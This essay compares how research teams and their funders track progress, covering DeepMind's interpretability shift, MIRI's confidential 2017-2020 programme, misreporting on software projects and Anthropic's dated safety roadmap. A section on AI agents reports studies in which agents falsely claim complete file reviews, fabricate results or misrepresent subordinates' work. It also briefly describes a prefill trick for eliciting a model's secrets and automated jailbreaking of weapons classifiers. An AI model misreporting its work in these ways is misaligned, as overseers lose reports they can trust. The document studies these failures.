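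A bad explanation is less likely to pass these tests than to score well on reconstruction. But the tests still don't show whether a better score makes an explanation more useful, a question DeepMind's team failed for a long time to ask about SAEs. The team wants to judge ambitious work by its results on outside tasks as well. A group that follows Gao's approach could track its scores on strict tests of understanding every month and try a practical task once or twice a year.

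### Whether the goals become too small

People may also choose smaller goals because those are the ones they can measure. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that full understanding could provide guarantees, such as certainty that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and asks what pragmatic work could offer that would be as valuable. A commenter on the team's post wrote that nobody could have predicted the effects of the most important breakthroughs, and that Newton, for example, would have struggled to explain how mechanics would be useful within ten years.

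The team concedes that it has, strictly speaking, given up on fully reverse-engineering models, and that undirected research may well produce the biggest discoveries. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field should do. But they think too many researchers already prefer it because it is satisfying, so the next researcher to join the field would do more good on practical problems.

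They also deny that short time boxes mean small goals. A researcher can spend two weeks on one approach to a hard problem, then try another. They describe the limit partly as a reminder to decide whether to continue, so someone who still has good ideas can keep going. This rule is more forgiving than a single extension. Researchers will probably use whichever rule suits the project they like, so a team that adopts time boxes should choose between the two at the start.

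### Assessments in 2026

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* (2026) supports the team's change of approach but points out that the team never explains how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the North Star. The team does warn about Goodhart's law, with the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now", and tells researchers to keep asking how the proxy could mislead them and to test it on different data. But the team doesn't say when to do this or what result should make them replace the task, and SAE researchers in 2024 could also have asked whether reconstruction mattered.

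A commenter on the team's post suggested a way to test a proxy before it fails. One technique for getting a model to reveal secrets is to start its answer for it, with words such as "My secret plan is", and let it continue. This works on many current models, but a more capable one might recognise the trick. Researchers could train a model to know about the technique and see whether the technique still works on it. If not, they would know that success on ordinary models was a poor guide to future ones. They could schedule a test like this every few months and decide in advance what score would make them change the task.

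Other groups have kept working on SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes them as a "valuable tool" and presents a new version that averages activity over a whole turn of a conversation. DeepMind's team had always expected SAEs to remain useful for some things, but it cut back because it no longer believed they were useful enough to justify most of a team's time. Other groups' continued work therefore doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

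## MIRI's confidential research programme, 2017 to 2020

DeepMind's team published the tests that led it to move away from SAEs, so outsiders could judge the decision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ended its main research programme in 2020 after keeping most of the results private. Donors could follow its hiring and spending closely, but they had to rely on its leaders' account of how the research was going.

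### The new directions

Since 2013 MIRI had worked mostly on Agent Foundations, a mathematical agenda about how an ideal reasoner should think and make decisions. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its senior staff had come to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of thinking people can) sooner than they previously had. They planned to spend the year on new directions that were "very preliminary and exploratory". This work would stay private until at least late 2017, and in the autumn MIRI would decide how much effort to put into it and whether to make any of it public.

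MIRI evidently decided to continue, because by December it aimed to hire about ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers (MIRI, 2017). In the same document, it warned donors that most things tried in an experiment don't work.

In November 2018, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, described the research more fully in *2018 Update*, though without technical details. Most current AI systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors and produces systems that are hard to understand. Soares (2018) explained that MIRI was looking for a different foundation that people could understand from the start. It also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software.

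Soares called the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". In one of his examples, even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can learn concepts that clear this up.

This is a sensible aim for basic research, but it is very hard to track. Outsiders can't check a reduction in a researcher's confusion the way they can check a proof. Soares acknowledged that, for now, people would have to recognise progress mostly through abstract arguments, with little support from working demonstrations. He said MIRI had ideas about which short-term feats indicate progress, but he didn't list them.

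### Reasons for secrecy

Under the policy Soares announced, MIRI kept results internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous research.

MIRI worried that a good theory of safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation, which makes the answer more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory can't classify pictures by itself, but it was central to developing the machine learning systems that can. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of these its own results would resemble.

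Soares also thought secrecy helped people think. Researchers who might have to publish an idea tended to avoid it until they had considered how others could misuse it. Researchers reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. The policy also saved time. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) reports that Soares considered the time spent drafting papers one of the institute's main errors that year.

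An outside reader, responding in *On MIRI's new research directions*, called the policy "quite sensible", largely because it would help researchers focus.

Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less feedback from other scientists, and donors would find it harder to judge whether its work was worth supporting. He thought MIRI could now accept this partly because it was less short of money. It had raised $5.85 million in 2017 and spent just under $2.1 million, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018). With that much in reserve, it could continue for some time without persuading new donors.

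### What donors heard each year

MIRI updated donors on the programme in fundraising posts each winter, including MIRI (2018) and MIRI (2019). *2018 in review* (MIRI, 2019) gave a longer account of 2018, and MIRI (2020) announced that the institute was changing its strategy.

| Date | The private research | New research staff since late 2017 | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Exploratory, with no promise of immediate success | Goal of about ten by the end of 2019 | $2.1M in 2017 |
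| November 2018 | Leaders excited; nobody expects the work to die soon | Three | $3.5M expected for 2018 |
| May 2019 | "Steady and significant" progress, but much slower than MIRI would like | Three, with six to eight likely by the end of the year | $3.75M in 2018 |
| December 2019 | Slower than expected, but MIRI "remain[s] excited" | Eight, with a ninth about to start | About $6M in 2019 |
| December 2020 | Limited progress; the main project has "largely failed" | Some staff leaving | Slightly above $7.4M in 2020 |

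MIRI nearly met its hiring goal, and the research team reached 20 people in early 2020. In December 2017 MIRI predicted a 2019 budget of $3.5 million, but it spent about $6 million that year. From 2017 to 2020 it spent roughly $19 million, which also covers Agent Foundations, workshops, a new office and the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. The reports don't give a separate figure for the private programme, which MIRI described as its largest focus.

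MIRI's public assessment of the research worsened gradually. In May 2019 it still said that progress was in line with its high expectations, and attributed the slow pace partly to the usual difficulties of developing software. That December, Soares wrote that he was disappointed and had expected "more exciting results sooner". A donor who read both posts could have noticed the change a year before the programme ended.

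In the December post, MIRI also appealed for $1 million and announced plans to hire about ten more research staff by the end of 2021. Four months later, MIRI (2020) announced its largest grant so far, $7.7 million over two years. Together with an earlier grant from the same funder, it would cover about 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

MIRI published forecasts that outsiders could check, but only for its public research. Each year one of its leaders predicted progress in several areas on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and MIRI later published scores for its actual progress. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), the researcher Scott Garrabrant predicted two 3s and three 2s. The results were three 2s and two 1s, and three of the five areas fell short. MIRI warned that these scores were not a good guide to its overall progress, because more of the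 year's work had stayed private than Garrabrant expected. It made no predictions for 2019 because it couldn't tell what it would disclose.

When MIRI merged some of its research areas in 2018, it pointed out that the change made its 2016 predictions look more accurate than they had been, because errors in opposite directions now cancelled out.

MIRI could have scored the private programme in the same way. Donors would have learned more from a prediction of 4 and a result of 2 than from "steady and significant", and the scores would not have revealed how any algorithm worked. MIRI would still have been scoring its own work, but its leaders would have had to say in advance what they expected.

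### How MIRI's leaders judged progress

Soares gave the most specific public account of the programme from the inside in December 2019. He described "steadily feeling less confused each week than the week before". He and his colleagues would get stuck, stare at a problem for hours, and realise that they had been thinking about it wrongly. Sometimes they found that one tool, such as order theory (the mathematics of ranking and comparison), suited three problems that had seemed unrelated.

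Other staff could say little about the work. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris describes his part in the private research as thinking about various kinds of maths and doing implementation work.

Feeling less confused probably reflects some learning, but it is a poor way to detect a stall, because researchers can keep tidying up their ideas without getting nearer to a result. Soares distinguished deconfusion from the exciting results he hoped it would lead to on the main obstacles to alignment, and he expected to see some of those results "reasonably soon". But he didn't publish a date, so donors couldn't tell when the results were overdue.

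He also said that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research, which is true and makes it harder to know when to stop. Suppose a sound programme produces a sizeable result every two years on average, and an unsound one never does. The sound programme has a 37% chance of producing no sizeable result in two years and a 22% chance of producing none in three. Someone who initially gave a programme a 50% chance of being sound would lower that to 27% after two years without a sizeable result and 18% after three.

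With these invented numbers, continuing in December 2019 could still make sense, since a small chance of a new foundation for safe AI may be worth a few million dollars. The case for hiring another ten people would be weaker than in 2017.

### What the main funder checked

Small donors often rely on a large funder to examine an organisation more closely than they can. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later provided about half of MIRI's budget, asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to review MIRI's recent work. One of its staff also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

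The advisers compared the total output they had reviewed to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations but gave $500,000, partly because it wasn't confident in its own assessment. It expected to look again in more depth after two years. To renew the grant, it would probably need a stronger case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's separate machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

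Open Philanthropy renewed its support much sooner than that, granting $3.75 million over three years in October 2017. It did so largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but thought there was now a stronger case that it might be extremely valuable. The review covered Agent Foundations work, not the new programme. MIRI had by then cut back the machine learning agenda, and the researchers working on it had moved to other projects.

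A committee set the amounts of the next two grants. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) explains that members read material from each organisation, discussed it, and voted on how to divide a budget, and that the funder averaged their votes. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), which announces a $2.65 million grant, refers readers to earlier write-ups for the arguments, as does the announcement of the $7.7 million grant in 2020. Neither announcement assesses the private programme.

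Open Philanthropy admitted in 2019 that it wasn't giving organisations like MIRI as much oversight as it wanted to. It added that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated. Donors might therefore have been wrong to take the $7.7 million grant as a sign that somebody had examined the secret research.

### Whether it could have ended sooner

In December 2020 Soares wrote that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. The work was going too slowly given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter and said it would make its case to donors once its plans were firmer.

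This looks in many ways like a well-run bet. MIRI told donors from the start that the research might not work, gave it more than three years, and stopped within a year of Soares saying he was disappointed, even though a new two-year grant would have made it easy to carry on. Teams often keep putting money into a failing project because of what they have already spent, a pattern known as escalation of commitment. MIRI's leaders avoided that in the end. The terms of the grant probably helped, because it was for general support and they could admit that the project had failed without losing the funding.

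However, MIRI's account suggests that it could have found out sooner. During the pandemic, many of its researchers moved to quieter places where they lived and worked together. They reported shorter feedback cycles and more experiments on the most important questions, which led to more changes of direction. MIRI called the move away from the 2017 programme the biggest of these changes. If its researchers had worked this way in 2018, MIRI might have dropped the programme before doubling the team. Following Steinhardt's advice to start with the step most likely to fail would also have made that more likely.

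Outsiders could have reviewed the programme without making it public. Logical induction was also confidential when Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI in 2016, so MIRI presented it in person to two people working with Open Philanthropy, and both wrote reviews. MIRI could have shown the new programme to a couple of trusted reviewers every year in the same way, and asked them to publish only whether they thought it should continue. The committee may have seen similar reviews privately, but its grant announcements don't mention any.

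Outside reviewers might not have reached the right answer. Before the 2016 review, MIRI predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that was true, a bad review would have been weak evidence against the work. The advisers and the later reviewer of logical induction also came to quite different views of MIRI's work. Outside review would probably have given donors an earlier warning, but MIRI's leaders might reasonably have ignored it. I think faster experiments on the hardest questions would have been more likely to end the programme early.

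Outsiders can't tell why the programme failed. Soares wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Some of his colleagues still had hope for the theory. The December 2020 report doesn't describe the experiments, so another group looking for an alternative to gradient descent can't learn from it which approaches MIRI tried.

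## Why software project reports hide bad news

MIRI's donors had about a year's warning that its private research was in trouble, because Soares told them he was disappointed. Executives in charge of large software projects often get no warning. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) mentions the case of CONFIRM, a shared reservation system for Marriott, Hilton and a car rental company. When it failed, at a cost of $125 million, senior managers said they were surprised and blamed employees for not telling them the truth in time.

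Mark Keil, Jeff Smith and several colleagues have studied software projects since the late 1990s. Software managers usually know better than researchers what they are supposed to deliver, but they too report on projects they want to continue.

### How often reports are biased

In 2007, Snow, Keil and Wallace estimated how often status reports on high-risk software projects are biased. According to Keil and colleagues, they used a simulation model built from the opinions of a few risk experts and 56 project managers. The model suggests that 60% of these reports are biased, with about 40% making a project look better than it is and 20% making it look worse. The 60% figure comes from the model rather than from checking real reports against the facts.

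It still gives a rough idea of how far to trust good news. Suppose a funder has 100 projects and half are in trouble. An optimistic report describes a troubled project as fine, and a pessimistic report describes a healthy one as troubled. With the rates above, 20 of the 50 troubled projects and 40 of the 50 healthy ones would report good news, so 20 of the 60 good reports, or a third, would be wrong. The share may be higher in practice, since people with troubled projects have more reason to write optimistic reports.

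Iacovou, Thompson and Smith surveyed 561 project managers in 2009 about what they told their executives. Optimistic bias lowered the quality of reports, and lower-quality reports were associated with worse project performance. Managers' selective reporting depended on how powerful the executive was, how well the executive communicated, and how much the managers trusted the executive.

In *The Linkage Between Reporting Quality and Performance in Information Systems Projects*, Iacovou, Smith and Thompson (2005) found a link between good reporting and good project results. They surveyed senders and recipients of status reports separately, so the link doesn't rest only on the senders' perceptions. But the link doesn't prove that honest reports improve projects, because a manager whose project is going well has little bad news to hide.

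### Nine projects in one state government

For a 2014 study, Keil and colleagues spent ten months studying nine software projects in one US state's government and interviewed 95 people. Every project reported monthly to an oversight board that could cut off its funding. At the start, the board rated eight projects green, meaning routine, and the other yellow. The interviews revealed misreporting on eight of the nine, so at least seven of the projects that started green misreported at some point.

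Much of this stopped short of outright lying. The table gives the five tactics that managers described, with an invented research equivalent for each.

| Tactic | In the state projects | In a research team |
|---|---|---|
| Selective highlighting | Including a training schedule that couldn't meet its deadline, but not listing it as a risk | Putting the failed test in an appendix and leaving it out of the summary |
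| Reclassifying | Calling a project complete and moving the unfinished work to "phase 2" | Moving the failed test to "future work" |
| Redefining deliverables | Releasing software on time with much less in it | Meeting a milestone with three models instead of ten |
| Selecting numbers | Reporting contractors at the budgeted $60 an hour, whatever they really cost | Reporting the best of 23 runs |
| Changing labels | Splitting a project to stay under the board's $500,000 threshold | Calling a six-month project a series of two-week explorations |

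On another project, managers reported that the schedule had slipped but didn't explain why. The state had paid out half of the vendor budget by the time the vendor delivered 10% of the software's functions.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Some inaccurate reports are honest mistakes. The clearest evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested how much AI tools were speeding up 16 developers, who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, most of them taking a couple of hours, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

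Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The developers had no boss to please, and some of them had just spent weeks recording how long each task took. The measured times came from those records. But none of them could tell how long a task would have taken under the other condition, so their general impression was wrong. If a supervisor had asked in a weekly meeting whether AI was helping, they would have said yes and sincerely believed it. Sixteen people is a small sample, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere between 2% and 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from what the developers believed.

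The slowdown finding is out of date. In a follow-up reported in February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown. The real gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part.

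In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Some of the extra speed goes into work they wouldn't have bothered to do before, such as building a dashboard. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. AI has improved a great deal since early 2025, but a funder still can't learn much about a research team's progress from a report that the team is three times as fast.

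### Reluctance, blame and softening

Some people know that a project is in trouble but put off saying so. A state auditor described an instinct to believe you can overcome a problem and to leave reporting it until next month. For years, a board member in the same state had heard "one more month" from the managers of a public safety system. The system had cost more than $25 million, and after five years it was running as a pilot in three of the state's several dozen counties.

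A manager who delays reporting a problem in the hope that it will go away may not feel dishonest. If it does go away, a warning would have caused needless alarm. But each month of delay leaves others less time to help, and the manager then has to explain the previous month's silence as well as the problem.

Fear of blame makes it harder to report bad news. In experiments such as Smith, Keil and Depledge's (2001) *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, participants read about a failing project and say whether they would report it. Their answers depend on things like how much harm the failure would do, who is at fault, and whether they could shift the blame. Participants risk nothing by saying they would report a hypothetical project, so these experiments probably understate how reluctant people are to report a real one.

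Managers in the state government had seen what could happen to people who reported bad news. The board questioned managers in public meetings, sometimes in front of 50 people, and one manager said this made staff start hiding things. The person who wrote the status reports for the public safety system had a reputation for integrity. When the auditors noticed that an implementation plan was word for word the same as the previous year's, he reportedly told them that his superiors had ordered it. The agency soon took the reporting job away from him. Keil and colleagues call the episode suggestive because they couldn't establish why he lost the job, but his coworkers could still have concluded that it was for talking to the auditors.

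A warning can also weaken as it moves up an organisation, even if nobody decides to suppress it. Here is how news of the stalled deception probe from the earlier example might reach a funder.

| From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Team lead | 23 runs since week five and no real improvement. If the missed answers have nothing in common, we suggest dropping the method. |
| Team lead | Director | Progress on the probe has slowed. The pair are studying the remaining errors. |
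| Director | Funder | The probe now catches 74% of deceptive answers, up from 72%, and we are studying the rest. |

Every message is true, but the funder doesn't know that the project may be about to end. If each of the three writers passes a warning on intact 80% of the time, it reaches the funder intact about 51% of the time.

Keil, Smith and two colleagues reviewed 14 studies of software projects for *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014). According to Carrier Management (2014), they found that people report less accurately the more powerful they think the project's leader is, so putting a senior executive in charge of an important project can backfire. A safety group whose founder champions a project could easily have the same problem.

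### Executives who ignore warnings

People who receive bad news sometimes don't act on it. The review describes employees who took their concerns to people with the power to stop a project, without result. On one of the nine state projects, the auditors sent warning letters to an agency executive, who never told the project team about them. *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009) finds that decision makers are more likely to overrule a warning when they have an illusion of control or think the setting is highly political.

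Escalation of commitment is one explanation for this. MIRI's leaders avoided it in the end by dropping their programme. In the classic experiment, Staw's (1976) *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, participants played a company's financial head and chose one of two product divisions to receive an extra $10 million. They then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. For half of them, the division they had picked had done badly and the other had done well. Other participants did the same exercise, but somebody else had made the first choice. People gave much more to the failing division when they had picked it themselves.

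The result hasn't held up very well. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) repeated the experiment in Polish with 365 people, 50% more than Staw had. Participants gave more to whichever division was doing better, and it made no difference who had made the first choice. The replication left out a step in which people who made the first choice wrote a short justification for it, and that step could matter if people escalate to defend themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw.

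People do continue failing projects, but they may have reasons that a one-off exercise with imaginary money leaves out. Umphres (2020) reports four experiments and a replication, with 2,754 American adults, on how people judge someone who puts more into a project after an earlier investment. Participants rated that person as more competent, warm and confident than someone who didn't. When there was no earlier investment, the ratings were reversed. A research lead who is right to stop a project may therefore still look worse. Publishing the negative result and thanking the people who ended the project would reduce the harm to their reputation.

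### How accurately AI agents report their work

AI agents do a growing share of research and write many of the progress reports on it. They have no career to protect, but their reports are often inaccurate too.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents running on 12 models a folder of files to review, such as a set of mathematical proofs or the code for a payments service. The files all fitted within the models' memory, and the instructions did not encourage cheating. They then compared each agent's final report with the record of what it had opened, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

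The agents covered every file in only 32% of 1,140 reviews. They admitted that the review was incomplete in 13% of reviews, did not mention it in 19%, and falsely claimed to have read everything in 36%. About 80% of the reports on incomplete reviews were therefore misleading. Claude Opus 5 had the highest disclosure rate, admitting the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, while one version of GPT-5.6 did so in only 3 of 78. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

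Agents have done badly on whole research projects as well as on reviewing files. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems. Of the 135 papers, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the evidence and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't completed. None met the study's full standard, which also included criteria such as originality. An older test, MLR-Bench, found made-up or invalid results in about 80% of the cases its researchers inspected, according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026).

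Agents can do much better when their work is checked. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which one agent directed several others and was told to double-check their work. The researchers read the agents' raw output and code and found five cases where a subordinate agent had made up or misrepresented a result. The directing agent had caught all five before the final draft. These agents also began with more appealing claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. Seven of the study's 11 respondents had expected the agents to cherry-pick.

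Two projects are too few to show how often this works, and a directing agent doesn't always check. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them. The team lead and the director did the same with the probe pair's warning. Models released since these tests may be more candid, but a team that relies on agents should measure this on its own tasks.

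### Whether the proposed remedies work

Showing raw results makes several of these tactics harder. It works especially well with agents, because the software can keep a complete record of what they did. Smyth and colleagues, for example, could detect unread files without asking the agent. But teams shouldn't leave the record to the agent. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records. Submissions were supposed to include records such as a dated plan from before the tests and logs of each training run.

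Raw information is less useful when nobody has time to study it. The training schedule that couldn't meet its deadline was in the monthly reports "in black and white", as a supervisor put it, but the auditors missed it. They apparently also checked that each software release came out on time, but not what was in it. A short comparison with the original plan would have been more useful than extra pages. If each line of a status report lists the original milestone, the current one and the reason for any change, managers can't quietly move a date or shrink a deliverable.

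Asking more than one person helps if their answers are independent. In the example of the funder with 100 projects, a third of the projects with a good report were in trouble. If two people report separately on each project, with the same rates of bias, both give good reports on 8 troubled projects and 32 healthy ones, so a fifth of the projects with two good reports are in trouble. Conflicting reports are also useful, since 60% of the projects that get them are in trouble. These figures hold only if the second person doesn't copy the first or fear the same boss. Two agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake.

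The 2014 review recommends asking people at different levels of the organisation. On one state project, an observer said the only way to find out what was going on was to "talk to people in the hall". For a research group, this could be as simple as a funder speaking to a junior researcher without the team lead present.

Outside reviewers have a more mixed record. In the state government, many managers thought the board's scrutiny was unfair and useless, so they told it as little as possible. The auditors took this as a sign of incompetence or deception and asked for more information, and the managers became more evasive. Keil and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing cycle of distrust. Two auditors rated their confidence in the monthly reports from 33 projects. Most of their ratings were between 60% and 80%, and none was 100%.

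The study had no unaudited projects for comparison, so it doesn't show that reports would have been more honest without audits. Some scrutiny also improved reporting. The managers who had paid out half their vendor budget changed their reports after the auditors threatened an external audit at the agency's expense, and the auditors eventually relaxed their scrutiny. On the one project with no misreporting, managers had met with the auditors and agreed on what the reports should contain.

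The board was an unusually harsh reviewer. It could stop a project's funding, it questioned people in public, and its auditors used a secret checklist of more than 100 items. A reviewer who meets a research team privately and can help with its problems would give the team less reason to hide them. AI companies that bring in outside evaluators also have to choose how much to make public.

Protecting people who report trouble is the most direct way to address the fear of blame. *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects* (2009) finds that people are less willing to report problems in a climate of silence. Other studies suggest that anonymity and trust in a supervisor matter too. Most of this evidence comes from surveys and imagined scenarios, so it is unclear how much a formal policy would change what people write. What happens to the first person who speaks up probably matters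 more than the policy. Third Bit warns that if people think admitting a problem will be taken as evidence of incompetence, they will leave the problems part of the weekly update blank.

The 2014 review suggests a project management office, a separate group that managers can go to for advice before they have to tell their boss bad news. A small research group could ask a senior colleague from another team to do the same job.

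None of this helps when an executive hears the warning and continues anyway. A team can at least agree in advance who has to answer a warning and by when, and require a written reason for continuing.

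## Anthropic's dated public safety goals

Auditors of the state software projects often failed to notice when managers moved a date or shrank a deliverable. Anthropic's public list of safety goals makes such changes easier to spot. Every goal has a due date, and Anthropic logs changes to the list and archives the old wording.

Anthropic calls its list of dated safety goals the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It introduced the Roadmap in February 2026 with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its AI models. Under earlier versions, Anthropic said it would pause development if it couldn't first put strong enough safeguards in place. Version 3 dropped that promise. Anthropic describes the Roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments".

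The dates matter because Anthropic (2026) thinks its systems could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of the goals by then.

### Who sees the goals

Anthropic reports to its board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint board members. Besides the Roadmap, it must publish a Risk Report, its own assessment of how dangerous its models are, every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out who receives each document.

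| Reader | Roadmap | Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Redacted version, with a log of changes and an archive | Redacted version |
| Staff | Full version | Lightly redacted version; at least 200 people see everything |
| Board | Full version | The report and staff feedback on it, once the chief executive has approved it |
| Trust | Full version | The same as the board, plus regular briefings |

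Each Risk Report has to discuss changes to the Roadmap and any goals Anthropic missed, so the board and the Trust should learn of a missed goal within about six months. Since April 2026 the policy has also required regular briefings for the Trust on model training, tests of what models can do, safeguards and risk analyses. It doesn't specify how often the briefings happen or require them to cover the Roadmap.

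Giving staff the full Roadmap is probably a useful check, because people who worked on a goal can see whether their leaders have described the result accurately. If they think Anthropic has broken its policy, they can report it anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly update on such reports.

The board has to approve changes to the policy itself, but the policy has no such rule for changes to the Roadmap.

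### Results after eight months

Anthropic had closed seven goals by October 19, 2026, eight months after setting its first ones, counting two security projects separately. The outcomes here come from its own account in *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | First due | Stated confidence | Changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | High | None | Done; started two |
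| Write an internal report on policies for keeping customers' data | April 1, 2026 | High | None | Done on March 29; no follow-up goal |
| Plan a highly secure, isolated research environment | May 15, 2026 | None given | Moved to September 30 | "Broadly achieved", without the physical security |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | July 1, 2026 | None given | None | Recorded as done on July 8 |
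| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a specific model | September 30, 2026 | None given | Renamed | Done |
| Check that Claude's training and behaviour match its published principles | October 1, 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | One deadline reworded in July | Partly done; retired on October 19 |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside participants do | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | None | Done on October 6 |

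Someone scoring these goals as OKRs would probably give five full marks and the other two partial credit, for an average of about 0.9. At Google, that would suggest the goals weren't very ambitious. The two due in April certainly weren't, since Anthropic only had to write a report for one and choose and start some projects for the other.

Anthropic met both of the goals in which its confidence was high throughout, but two goals are too few to show whether its confidence is well judged. Ratings of "high" and "moderate" are also hard to check. If Anthropic gave probabilities, as Kuhn does for his milestones there, outsiders could eventually compare them with the results.

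Five goals were still open in October.

| Goal | Due | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Propose how governments can support outside evaluators embedded in AI companies | December 15, 2026 | Added in October |
| Automate investigations into attackers who misuse Claude | January 1, 2027 | None |
| Move towards central records of all critical AI development work, which AI searches for problems | January 1, 2027 | None |
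| Propose policies on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | January 15, 2027 | Added in October |
| Make a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Datacentre and platform security added in October |

Some of these goals will be hard to fail. Anthropic can meet the one on the pace of AI development by publishing an explanation of why it has no proposal, and almost any new records would count as moving towards central records.

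For the goals that closed in the autumn, the public learned the results 13 to 19 days after the work was finished or due. MIRI's donors, by comparison, sometimes waited most of a year for news of its private research.

### Automated red-teaming

Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations, to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. It also runs a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders who find jailbreaks that get past these classifiers. In February it set a goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the bounty's participants together. It had a technical plan but was only moderately confident of meeting the goal, because progress on a research problem is hard to predict.

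Anthropic finished almost three months early. Its automated system attempted eight questions from the bounty against each of three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty took weeks to months.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. The 24 comparisons aren't independent, because the same eight questions appear three times. But if the system were only as good as the best human submissions, it would beat them on all eight questions about one time in 256.

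Anthropic had also chosen the bounty as the comparison in February, so it couldn't look for a weaker one later. But it left the standard open to judgement by saying it would assess whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's, without defining "substantial". Having the best jailbreak for each question doesn't prove that the system found as many different weaknesses as hundreds of people did. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, but Anthropic's reported comparison used only its biological weapons classifiers.

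Anthropic plans to publish a longer account, which could settle both points. The company has removed the goal from the Roadmap and hasn't replaced it with a harder one.

### A deadline that moved

One of the two moonshot projects was to simulate, on a very small scale, how Anthropic would work under extreme security, including isolated networks, and how much productivity it would lose. In April, Anthropic set a May 15 deadline for the first phase, which was to list the components it would need and roughly analyze costs and timelines.

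On May 5 Anthropic moved the deadline to September 30. It said it was putting the resources into its broader list of security improvements for now, because it expected these to do more for safety. Early discussions had also made it doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

A team that was running late could give the same explanation, and Anthropic says it tries not to make goals less ambitious just because it can't carry them out. In Anthropic's favour, it announced the change before the deadline and had warned in April that it might give the project lower priority. The new date also kept to February's plan that each moonshot project should answer its main questions within six months. Outsiders can partly check the explanation in July 2027, when the goal that received the resources is due.

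Anthropic reported in October that it had built prototype environments, listed the security controls it needed and begun implementing them. It hadn't focused on the planned physical security work. Cutting a deliverable to meet a date was a tactic in the state software projects, but Anthropic disclosed its cut in the same update that announced the result.

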